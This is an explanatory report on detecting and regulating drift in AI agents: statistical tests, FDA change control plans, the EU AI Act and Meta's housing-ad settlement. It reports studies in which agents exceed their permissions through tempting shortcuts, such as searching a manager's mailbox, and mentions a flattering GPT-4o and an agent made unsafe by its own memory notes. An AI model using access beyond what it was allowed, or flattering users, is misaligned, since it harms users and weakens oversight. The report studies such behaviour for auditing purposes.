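A statistically significant change may be too small to matter. With 100,000 requests in each period, the shop could detect a rise from 2% to 2.2%, which might cost it very little. The 4% threshold has to come from a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

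### False alarms

A company will usually want to watch more than one behaviour. If it tests 20 behaviours every month at the 5% level and nothing changes, it should expect 12 false alarms a year (20 × 12 × 0.05). The chance of at least one in any month is 64% if the tests are independent. After investigating a dozen false alarms, staff may well ignore a real change.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 20 monthly tests then uses a level of 0.25%, and the expected number of false alarms falls to 0.6 a year. However, detecting the rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,170 runs per period instead of 1,140. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.25%, and raises an alarm for that behaviour and all those before it.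 This limits the expected share of alarms that are false to 5%, which is reasonable when an alarm only starts an investigation.

Looking at the data repeatedly causes the same problem. If the shop checks a growing sample five times and stops as soon as it sees p < 0.05, its false-alarm rate is about 14%. A sequential test allows for constant checking. The shop starts with a score of 1. Each improper refund doubles the score, because it is twice as likely at a rate of 4% as at 2%, and each correct refusal multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The shop raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the true rate remains 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the shop checks.

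At a true rate of 4%, the alarm comes after roughly 400 out-of-policy requests on average, and at 20% after fewer than 30. These numbers assume the shop knows the baseline rate of 2% precisely, so they are not directly comparable with the 1,140. A long period of good behaviour pushes the score close to zero, which delays a later alarm. Many factories use a version that never lets the score fall below 1. It reacts faster, but it will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes.

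Another way to avoid 20 separate tests is to combine the measures into one score. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index with 12 components, including the similarity of answers, the choice of tools and the rate of human intervention. It uses an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline and signals drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

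The paper's headline figures, including a 42% fall in task success and a threefold rise in human interventions, all come from Rath's simulation of 847 workflows. Rath did not observe any deployed agents, so the figures do not measure how often or how fast real agents drift. The index also has flaws. At a violation rate of 2%, the first 20 interactions have a 67% chance of containing no violations. A single score can also hide a serious change. Human intervention makes up about 7% of the index, so even if that component fell from perfect to zero, an index of 0.94 would drop only to about 0.87 and raise no alarm.

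### Why rerunning one task adds little

The figure of 1,140 assumes independent runs. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, provide evidence that running a few dozen test requests many times each adds much less information than it seems to. They gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's permissions. In one task, an agent asked to draft an email could also search a manager's mailbox. They call taking such a shortcut "authorization drift", although it happens within a single run and involves no change over time.

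Each model attempted each task four times, and whether a run contained a violation depended mostly on the task. For the three models that broke the rules most often, about 83 to 86% of runs contained a violation among tasks that had at least one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, committed violations in 57.1% of all its runs. If the four runs had been independent, about 97% of tasks would have had at least one violation, but only 66.2% did.

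Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Claude's figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.8, if the tasks' violation rates follow a standard bell- or U-shaped family called the beta distribution. With four runs per task, D is then 3.4. An auditor who ran 285 requests four times each would have 1,140 runs but only as much information as about 335 separate requests would provide. Cao and colleagues designed their tasks to tempt the models, so the correlation for ordinary refund requests could be quite different, and the shop should measure its own.

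This consistency also helps the shop compare two versions of its agent. If an unchanged agent nearly always gives the same answer to a given request, a different answer is good evidence that something has changed. The shop should therefore test many different requests once or twice each, and use the same requests every month.

Cao and colleagues also found that an agent can commit fewer violations while getting worse at its task. When they made one Qwen model plan all its steps before acting, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without violations, the share in which it completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. An audit that counted only violations would have recorded the improvement and missed the drop in task completion.

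### Dating a change and finding its cause

Once a test has detected a change, the auditor can date it by testing saved versions of the agent. If the shop kept a copy of the agent's memory every week for 26 weeks, the auditor can test the middle copy, see which half contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. Five rounds are enough to find the week. At about 50 runs per copy, finding the week of the rise to 20% would take about 250 runs. Chance could mislead the auditor in one of the rounds, so the copies on either side of the answer are worth testing more thoroughly. The method works well for an abrupt change, like the one Shao and colleagues saw in their simulated agent, but less well for a gradual change, which has no single date.

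To find the cause, the auditor can change one part at a time. Aliabadi (2026) did this in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* with coding agents that worked on a personal collection of documents. He recreated five past failures in isolated copies of the collection, with and without the rule or automatic check he added in response. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. Only one fix, a check for outdated counts, still made a difference.

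Aliabadi ran each condition three times and calls the results exploratory. Three runs are too few to rule out a cause, since a failure that happens 30% of the time has about a one in three chance of being missed. The design is still the right one for the refund agent. The auditor would run the same requests with all four combinations of January's and June's memory and instructions. If improper refunds rose with June's memory under either set of instructions, the memory would be the cause. If they rose only with June's memory and June's instructions together, neither alone would explain the change. The model is harder to test because the provider may have withdrawn the January version. In that case, if restoring January's memory, instructions and tools did not bring the improper refund rate back down to 2%, the model would be the most likely cause.

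## Approving changes in advance: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

A test can show the kitchen shop that its refund agent has changed, but not whether the shop should have sought approval first. Regulators of medical devices have faced a similar problem for several years. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a list of future changes together with the device. The EU's AI Act has a similar but shorter rule for high-risk AI systems. Both rules work best for a system with one well-defined job, so they suit some agents much better than others.

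### How a change control plan works

FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers that want to retrain their software frequently must therefore either submit many applications or forgo improvements.

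In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It allows FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's authorisation. The manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the plan without a new application, provided the device keeps its intended use. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is guidance and not binding, recommends three parts:

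- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often to expect it. It also specifies whether software or a person will make the change, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt separately.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and commits the manufacturer to dropping a change that fails, unless the failure turns out to have nothing to do with the plan.
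- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that it also covers when a change still needs a new application. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer does not follow the protocol, it will probably need a new application. If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply, so a minor fix needs only an internal record. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its plan without applying is selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which FDA can seize.

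### Fibresolve's plan and its first update

Fibresolve is a program that reads CT scans of the lungs and reports either "suggestive of IPF" or "inconclusive". Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. FDA authorised the program in 2024. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the program detected 55% of IPF cases in 137 patients with suitable scans, and correctly gave no IPF finding for 82% of the others. The corresponding figures for a panel of five experts were 20% and 95%.

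FDA disagreed with how the manufacturer, Imvaria, defined success. Imvaria compared the program's detection rate with that of the experts, who missed most cases because their criteria were strict, but compared its other score with a fixed threshold of 80%. Both choices favoured the program. FDA found a "small probable benefit" and required a further study after release, partly because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018.

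This authorisation did not include a change control plan. FDA's database shows that the agency received Imvaria's application for one on 30 June 2025 and cleared it on 7 November, 130 days later. The plan in FDA (2025) permits three changes: altering the model's architecture, adding training data, and adding inputs such as age, sex and lung-function results. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the previous one, under the same statistical standards as the original device.

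Imvaria then built a second version that uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity alongside the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Several of the researchers work for Imvaria.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
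|---|---|---|---|
| IPF cases detected | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other cases correctly not flagged | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required the statistics to rule out a loss of 10 points or more on either measure, and version 2 passed easily. The improvement is uncertain, though. The two versions disagreed on only about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

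The case still shows the mechanism working as intended. Imvaria made a substantial technical change, tested it against the version FDA had already reviewed, and needed no second application. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date the plan to the original authorisation, while FDA's records date it to November 2025. This discrepancy matters because an auditor would need the right date to check whether an update had permission.

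### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The public records for 72% of the plans mentioned all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of updates.

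Use of these plans may be rising. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 authorisations between April and June 2026, of which 12 (14%) mention a plan. The two counts come from different sources and may not use the same criteria, so the size of any increase is uncertain.

No one seems to have published a count of plans that let a device update itself. FDA is willing to consider such plans, and suggests that manufacturers limit what an automatic update may change. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, marketed devices are generally locked after authorisation and change only through controlled updates. FDA also has little or no experience of authorising devices built on generative AI, the technology behind most agents. The existing plans are therefore good evidence about scheduled retraining but weak evidence about a system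 that changes every day.

### How the AI Act treats change

The AI Act's rules on change apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or judging creditworthiness. The Act places most duties on the provider, the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements including those on data, logging, human oversight and accuracy.

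Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after release, it exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

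This resembles the American plan but is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. Approval is also weaker in many cases, because for most Annex III purposes the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself and so approves its own list of permitted changes. FDA reviews a manufacturer's list before the manufacturer can rely on it.

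Several other articles help to reveal changes:

- Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically, including events that help to identify a possible substantial modification.
- Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs to later decisions, which the Act calls feedback loops.
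- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life and check that it still complies.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act addresses a weakness in American monitoring. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture a gradual decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adding to an agent's memory involves no training, so it would never reach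 this threshold, however much the agent's behaviour changed.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. An amending law adopted in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2028 as the date for AI in medical devices. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so the definition of a significant change will also determine whether the duties apply to them.

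Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues still considered the term ambiguous, and no Commission guidance appears to settle how the term applies to an agent's memory.

### The refund agent under both sets of rules

Neither regime covers the kitchen shop's refund agent. It is not a medical device, and Annex III does not cover appliance complaints. Improper refunds could therefore rise from 2% to 20% without triggering any of these duties. It is still worth considering how the rules would apply to it, because many high-risk agents will also have fixed weights and a memory that grows every day.

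An American-style plan could handle this agent reasonably well. In the description of modifications, the supplier would state that the agent adds notes automatically, every day and separately in each shop. The protocol would require the supplier to rerun the saved test requests with the current memory and to act if improper refunds reached 4%. It would also need a minimum rate for granting valid refunds.

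Timing is the main difficulty. FDA expects a manufacturer to test a change before releasing it, but a note can influence the agent as soon as the agent rereads it. The supplier could keep the last approved memory in use and hold back new notes until the whole updated memory had passed a weekly test. The agent would learn more slowly, but one misleading note could not affect thousands of customers before anyone had checked it. Testing would be expensive, because a supplier with 1,000 shops would have 1,000 different memories, and a pass for one would be little evidence that the others would pass.

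The AI Act leaves more questions open. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. An agent that becomes more generous because of its notes fits that description, though the shop's supplier might argue that an agent with fixed weights does not "continue to learn". This matters mostly for Article 15, whose rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn. If a refund earns five stars and the agent's note about it leads to more refunds, that is a feedback loop, but the Act does not make clear whether excessive generosity is a "biased" output.

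It is also unclear how broad a supplier's plan can be. A plan stating that "the agent will learn from customers" would describe nearly any change to the agent. Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, so the better reading is that the supplier must also state how far performance may move. A plan that allowed improper refunds to vary between 1% and 4% would then exempt a rise to 3% but not a rise to 20%.

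Whether the rise to 20% affects compliance depends partly on what the supplier declared. The Act sets no accuracy figure of its own, but Article 15 requires providers to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If the supplier declared that the agent wrongly grants fewer than 4% of out-of-policy requests, a rate of 20% contradicts that declaration. If it declared only that customers were satisfied, the agent might still comply.

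It is most defensible to call the change material when the agent, tested with its current memory, reaches a limit that the supplier fixed in advance, which is 4% for this agent. Adding a note is not material in itself, because most notes change nothing important. Regulators also shouldn't wait for a change to the weights, since Shao and colleagues' simulated agent became unsafe while its weights stayed the same.

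| Event | Under an American-style plan | Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds notes and still passes its tests | Permitted, if the plan covers memory | Not substantial |
| Improper refunds reach 4% | The supplier must not release the new memory | Probably substantial if the supplier declared a lower rate; otherwise unclear |
| The model's developer replaces the weights without notice | New application likely, unless the plan covers it and the supplier tests it first | Substantial if unplanned and it affects compliance |
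| Customers learn which complaints work, but the agent responds as before | No modification; monitoring should notice | No change to the system; a matter for Article 72 |
| The shop has the agent judge who is creditworthy enough to pay by instalments | New intended use, so a new application | The agent becomes high-risk and the shop becomes its provider |

The shop is clearly responsible in the last row because it chose the new purpose, but responsibility is much less clear when memory causes the change. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system. Here, though, the supplier designed the memory, customers supplied the experiences and the agent wrote the notes, while the shop only kept using the product as intended. Holding the supplier responsible seems fairer, since it chose to sell an agent that changes itself, but the text does not settle who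 is responsible.

The logging rule's retention period is also too short for detecting slow drift. If the shop deleted each log after six months, investigators starting in September could not see how the agent behaved in January. American device makers must keep quality records for a device's expected life, and for at least two years. Those records mostly concern design and testing, but a similar period would suit an agent's saved memories and test results.

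### Agents whose changes nobody can list

Advance approval is attractive because the alternatives are poor. Companies will leave known faults in place if they need fresh permission for every change, but if they never need it, the original approval soon applies to a product that no longer exists. A plan approved in advance lets a company improve its product while the tests stay fixed. It also requires the company to decide what counts as failure before it has an update it wants to release. OpenAI had set no limit on sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o, which shows the value of deciding this early.

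However, a company has to know in advance what it will want to change. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. Freyer and colleagues discuss a December 2025 proposal to bring such plans into EU medical-device law. They object that the plans cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate, which excludes open-ended adaptation. The proposal also does not address agentic systems. A developer of a general-purpose agent cannot predict which tools its customers will connect next year, let alone what the agent will store in its memory.

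Fibresolve suggests a partial answer. Its plan permits "model architecture modification", which could mean replacing almost the entire model. FDA could accept such a broad change because the program does one thing and gives one of two answers, so 300 cases with known diagnoses can test any version of it. The plan only had to specify how Imvaria would test a new design, not predict what the design would be.

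The refund agent is closer to Fibresolve than to a general assistant, because it has a written policy, a few possible outcomes and a stock of old cases to test it on. An assistant that books travel, writes code and answers medical questions has no comparable test set, and passing tests in one area would not show that it was safe in another. A plan should therefore cover the agent in a particular job, with the deployer's instructions, tools and memory, rather than the general model underneath. This gives deployers and their suppliers more work, and they could follow the protocol only if the model's developer told them when the model changed.

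The approach also fails for agents whose job keeps expanding. Each new task may need new tests, and FDA will rarely accept a plan that changes what a device is for. Innolitics reports that 12 of the devices cleared between April and June 2026 used a faster route for manufacturers changing their own devices, including changes that added new patient populations and new outputs. When an agent takes on a new task, that route is a better model than a plan approved in advance, because someone outside the company reviews the change itself before it reaches customers.

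### Small permitted changes that add up

Even if a plan keeps each change safe, the changes together can be unsafe. If every update may be worse than the last by up to m, then k updates can make the product worse by k × m. Suppose the supplier allowed the rate of improper refunds to rise by one percentage point a month. The rate could go from 2% in January to 7% in June and 13% in December, and the agent would pass every monthly test. If each test instead compared the agent with its January version and set a limit of 4%, the agent would fail in March, when it reached that limit.

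This is a concern for Fibresolve because its 10-point margin is wide. Version 1 detected 41% of IPF cases, so a version that lost nearly 10 points would miss almost a quarter of the patients it used to find. An update that measured 4 points worse than the previous version might well pass the comparison, and so might the next update if it lost another 4 points.

Fixed minimum scores provide some protection. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested whether detection was significantly above 30% and the other score significantly above 80%. The first update to lower detection by 4 points, to 31 of the 83 IPF patients, would fail on these patients because detection would no longer be significantly above 30% (p ≈ 0.09).

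FDA's guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version before it. Similarly, under the statute, a manufacturer that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an older one with a plan must compare it with the version FDA reviewed, not one that has since changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as the baseline only after FDA has cleared it in a new application.

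The AI Act has no explicit rule on how to treat small changes that add up. Its definition of "substantial modification" refers to "a change", so a provider could treat each note in the agent's memory as a separate change that doesn't affect compliance on its own. But the definition also refers to the initial assessment, which suggests comparing the present system with the one the provider assessed. The Commission's guidelines should adopt the second reading, because the first would allow unlimited drift in small enough steps.

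Afdideh and colleagues demonstrate the use of a fixed reference with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They retrained the model ten times and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. The original detected 72.3% of cases. They set the system to reject any version that detected fewer than 65%, and to send a version for clinical review if it detected fewer than 66% or scored more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. One later version detected 70.2%, so only the comparison with the original sent it to review. The team chose these thresholds for illustration and designed the data to provoke the decline. The experiment shows that the rule works as written, but not how often real models would need it.

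A fixed test set becomes less informative with repeated use. If a supplier tries 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best score, some of that score will be luck. The cases also become outdated. Scans from 2005 to 2018 allow a fair comparison of Fibresolve's two versions, but they cannot reveal a problem with newer scanners. An auditor should therefore hide part of the test set from the supplier and add recent cases, while keeping the old ones for comparison with the baseline.

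Recent cases can also show when the old tests no longer resemble real use. Afdideh and colleagues compared patient data from two hospitals to test whether their system could detect a change of population. In batches of 500 patients, it detected the difference every time and raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. In batches of 25, it was much less reliable. The refund agent's supplier could compare each month's complaints with January's in the same way, and write new test requests when customers started asking for different things.

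## Meta's housing-advertisement settlement: a numerical limit checked every four months

A company cannot get future changes approved in advance if it is unable to list them. Regulators can instead let the system change freely and limit its results, as a US court settlement with Meta did. Meta's software constantly learns which Facebook and Instagram users to show each advertisement to. From January 2023, the settlement limited how far the audience for most housing ads could differ, by sex and estimated race, from the audience the advertiser had asked for. An agent that keeps learning poses much the same problem for regulators, although Meta's software is not itself an agent.

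### The complaint and the settlement

Nearly six years before the settlement, ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers exclude African Americans from seeing housing ads. Facebook restricted such targeting after a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but this did not solve the problem. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier studies in which the platform's own algorithms skewed an ad's audience even though the advertiser had chosen neutral targeting.

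The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, in its first case challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta used information related to sex and race to predict which ads a user would find relevant, and that this changed who saw housing ads.

The two sides filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court made no finding of liability. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available. For housing ads, it stopped using a tool that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and it promised to build a Variance Reduction System.

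The agreement originally contained no numerical limit. The parties had until December 2022 to negotiate one, and if they failed, the settlement would lapse and the government could resume its lawsuit. They reached a deal after a short extension, and the Justice Department (2023) told the court that the settlement would therefore run until 27 June 2026.

### Measuring one advertisement

An impression is one display of an ad. An ad's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Its actual audience is the part of that group to whom Meta has shown the ad. Variance measures the difference between the two:

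V = ½ Σ |e_g − d_g|

Here d_g is group g's share of this ad's impressions, and e_g is the group's share of all the ad impressions the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. V is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two sets of shares match.

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to 10,000 eligible users, half of them women. Women received 55% of the group's ad impressions in the past 30 days, perhaps because they used Facebook more, and this share is the baseline. Meta shows the landlord's ad 2,000 times, 860 of them (43%) to women. The variance by sex is ½(|0.55 − 0.43| + |0.45 − 0.57|), or 12%, so 240 impressions would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. This ad exceeds both of the settlement's limits, 10% and 5%. If the baseline had counted people instead of impressions, the variance would have been 7%.

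The calculation for race uses four groups:

| Group | Baseline share | Share of this ad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| White | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Other | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance is half that, 8%, which is within the 10% limit. Yet African American users received about a third fewer impressions than their baseline share implies. Meta could even show the ad to no one in a group that made up 9% of the baseline and still meet the limit, as long as no other group's share fell. The "other" category can also hide a shortfall for Asian users if another group within it gains share.

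### Changing who sees the ad

When Meta has a space to fill on a user's screen, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana and colleagues give the formula:

Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. The Variance Reduction System multiplies the bid by a number to make the ad more or less likely to win. In an invented auction, a bid of 2.00, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.01 give a total of 0.05, which loses to a rival's 0.055. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 raises the total to 0.058, and the ad wins.

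The system waits until enough people have seen the ad, then measures the ad's variance. A trained model receives this measurement and a numerical summary of the user who might see the ad next, but not the user's sex or race. It can then adjust the bid up or down. The system repeats the measurement while the ad runs. Meta doesn't tell advertisers about these adjustments or what they cost.

### Estimated race and added noise

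Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but has no record of their race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method uses census statistics to calculate how likely a person with a given surname and ZIP code is to belong to each group. Meta assigns the person to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. A higher cutoff would misclassify fewer people but leave more unassigned. The method is probably least accurate for people who live where few others share their race, which is a weakness in a case about housing.

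Meta also adds random noise to the group totals, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the first report by the settlement's outside reviewer, used made-up users and ads to test the effect of this noise. Meta processed the same data 30 times with noise, and Guidehouse processed it once without. The noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and reduced the share of ads within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%.

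Noise therefore tended to make Meta look worse, because a random error is more likely to push two similar sets of shares apart than to bring them closer. It also made the figures for individual ads unreliable. One ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across the 30 runs, although its audience had not changed.

### Targets and results

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance was within a limit over a four-month reporting period. Separate tests applied to ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000, so ads in the second group counted in both tests. The targets rose in three stages during 2023, and the December targets stayed in force.

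The table compares targets with results from Guidehouse's first report and its two later reports of the same title (March 2024 and October 2024).

| Impressions, group and limit | April 2023: target | April 2023: result | Final target | December 2023: result | August 2024: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more, sex, 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more, sex, 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
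| 300 or more, race, 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more, race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000, sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000, sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000, race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Over 1,000, race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The lower targets for the group that includes small ads make sense, because chance affects small ads more. If Meta showed an ad 300 times at random to an evenly split audience, its variance by sex would exceed 5% about 7% of the time. With 1,000 impressions, that would happen about 0.1% of the time.

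Meta met every target in these three periods, though by as little as 1.2 points for race in December 2023. The targets were fairly lenient, because almost a fifth of ads could exceed the 10% limit for race. The settlement set no maximum variance for those ads, so 60% counted the same as 11%.

### What Guidehouse could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse, a consulting firm, as the reviewer and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. The agreement excluded any firm that either side had already consulted in the matter. For each reporting period, Meta supplied impression totals for every ad, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly.

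An exact match confirms Meta's arithmetic but does not show that its data were accurate. If Meta had miscounted impressions, Guidehouse would have reproduced the error. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's internal data and ran no test ads.

Guidehouse's tests with made-up data were more revealing, because Meta discovered a real fault it had missed while examining the results. Meta estimates the composition of an eligible audience from a sample of up to 6,000 users. In late 2023, about 10% of samples contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested, ten times the rate at which Meta's software should raise an alert.

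Guidehouse had about five weeks of data on the fault, which it extrapolated to four months. It concluded that the possible effect on coverage was smaller than the margin by which Meta had met its targets. It treated samples of at least 385 users as large enough, because a random sample of that size has a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin of error seems generous when the stricter limit on variance is itself 5%, although Meta takes new samples daily, so some of the errors should cancel out.

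The results also depended on Meta recognising housing ads, since any ad it missed would be left out. The agreement therefore required Meta to check a sample of ads every four months and report how many it had wrongly included or missed.

On paper, Guidehouse could request any information it considered necessary. If Meta objected, the two had ten business days to settle the dispute. If they failed, the government and Meta had 20 more before they had to go to court.

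Enforcement of the targets was much slower. The first reporting period ended on 30 April 2023, Meta reported on 30 May, and Guidehouse confirmed the results on 29 June. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it planned to fix the problem. The government could use the agreement's dispute procedure for missed targets only after two failed periods in a row, and it then had to allow at least 60 days for talks. On that timetable, a failure that began on 1 January would reach a judge at the end of December.

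### Whether the limit reduced harm

In 2025 Imana and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent evaluation of how the Variance Reduction System affects real ads. They bought pairs of campaigns for the same ad, one with the system and one without, using only tools available to ordinary advertisers. The system reduced variance, but the campaigns that used it reached fewer people and cost more per person reached.

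The higher cost matters to people looking for homes, because an advertiser with a fixed budget will reach fewer of them. If the cost per person rose from 5 cents to 6, for example, a $100 budget would reach 1,667 people instead of 2,000. The researchers' own campaigns are a small part of Meta's market, so they are better evidence that the increase exists than of its average size.

Imana and colleagues also identified three ways Meta could have met the targets without improving access to housing. None of them is evidence that Meta did so deliberately.

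First, the targets were based on impressions, not people. Meta could meet the target for women on the landlord's ad by showing it repeatedly to the same women.

Meta could also have reduced delivery to the group that was seeing more of an ad, without increasing delivery to anyone else. In the landlord's case, cutting men's impressions from 1,140 to about 704 would bring the variance to zero, but no additional woman would see the ad.

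Every ad above the minimum size counted equally. Suppose 917 of 1,000 ads met the 10% limit and had 2,000 impressions each, while the other 83 exceeded it and had a million each. Meta would meet its 91.7% target for sex even though about 98% of impressions came from ads over the limit.

Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget and found that it reached more people in every demographic group at a lower cost than Meta's system. Some extra cost might be reasonable if fairer delivery required it, but the higher cost of Meta's system seems to come from its design.

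Meta presented the system as an advance in fairness. Austin (2023), Meta's deputy general counsel, acknowledged in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that approaches to algorithmic fairness were still evolving but argued that the company could not wait for consensus. Meta voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit ads in October 2023. Austin's statement predates Imana and colleagues' evaluation, so it does not address their criticisms.

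### When supervision was due to end

The court's authority over the settlement lasted only for its term, which was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, an early termination or any plan for the Variance Reduction System after that date.

The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering May to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Five more reporting periods should have ended before the settlement did, so the page covers only half of the total. Guidehouse may have continued to report privately, since the agreement required it to send its findings to the government and Meta but did not require anyone to publish them.

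Meta's developer page *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still bars housing advertisers from choosing users by sex or ZIP code. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes similar restrictions in a version of Meta's rules from 17 November. But these rules limit what advertisers can choose, whereas the Variance Reduction System changed how Meta's algorithm delivered their ads. Without an announcement, outsiders would have to repeat Imana and colleagues' paired campaigns to find out whether the system still works.

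### Using the approach for agents

A limit on results removes the need to decide which changes to an agent are material. Meta could retrain its models whenever it liked, as long as its ads met the targets. The same approach would cover an agent whose weights stay fixed while its memory grows. It would also catch a fault present since the agent's release, which a drift audit would miss.

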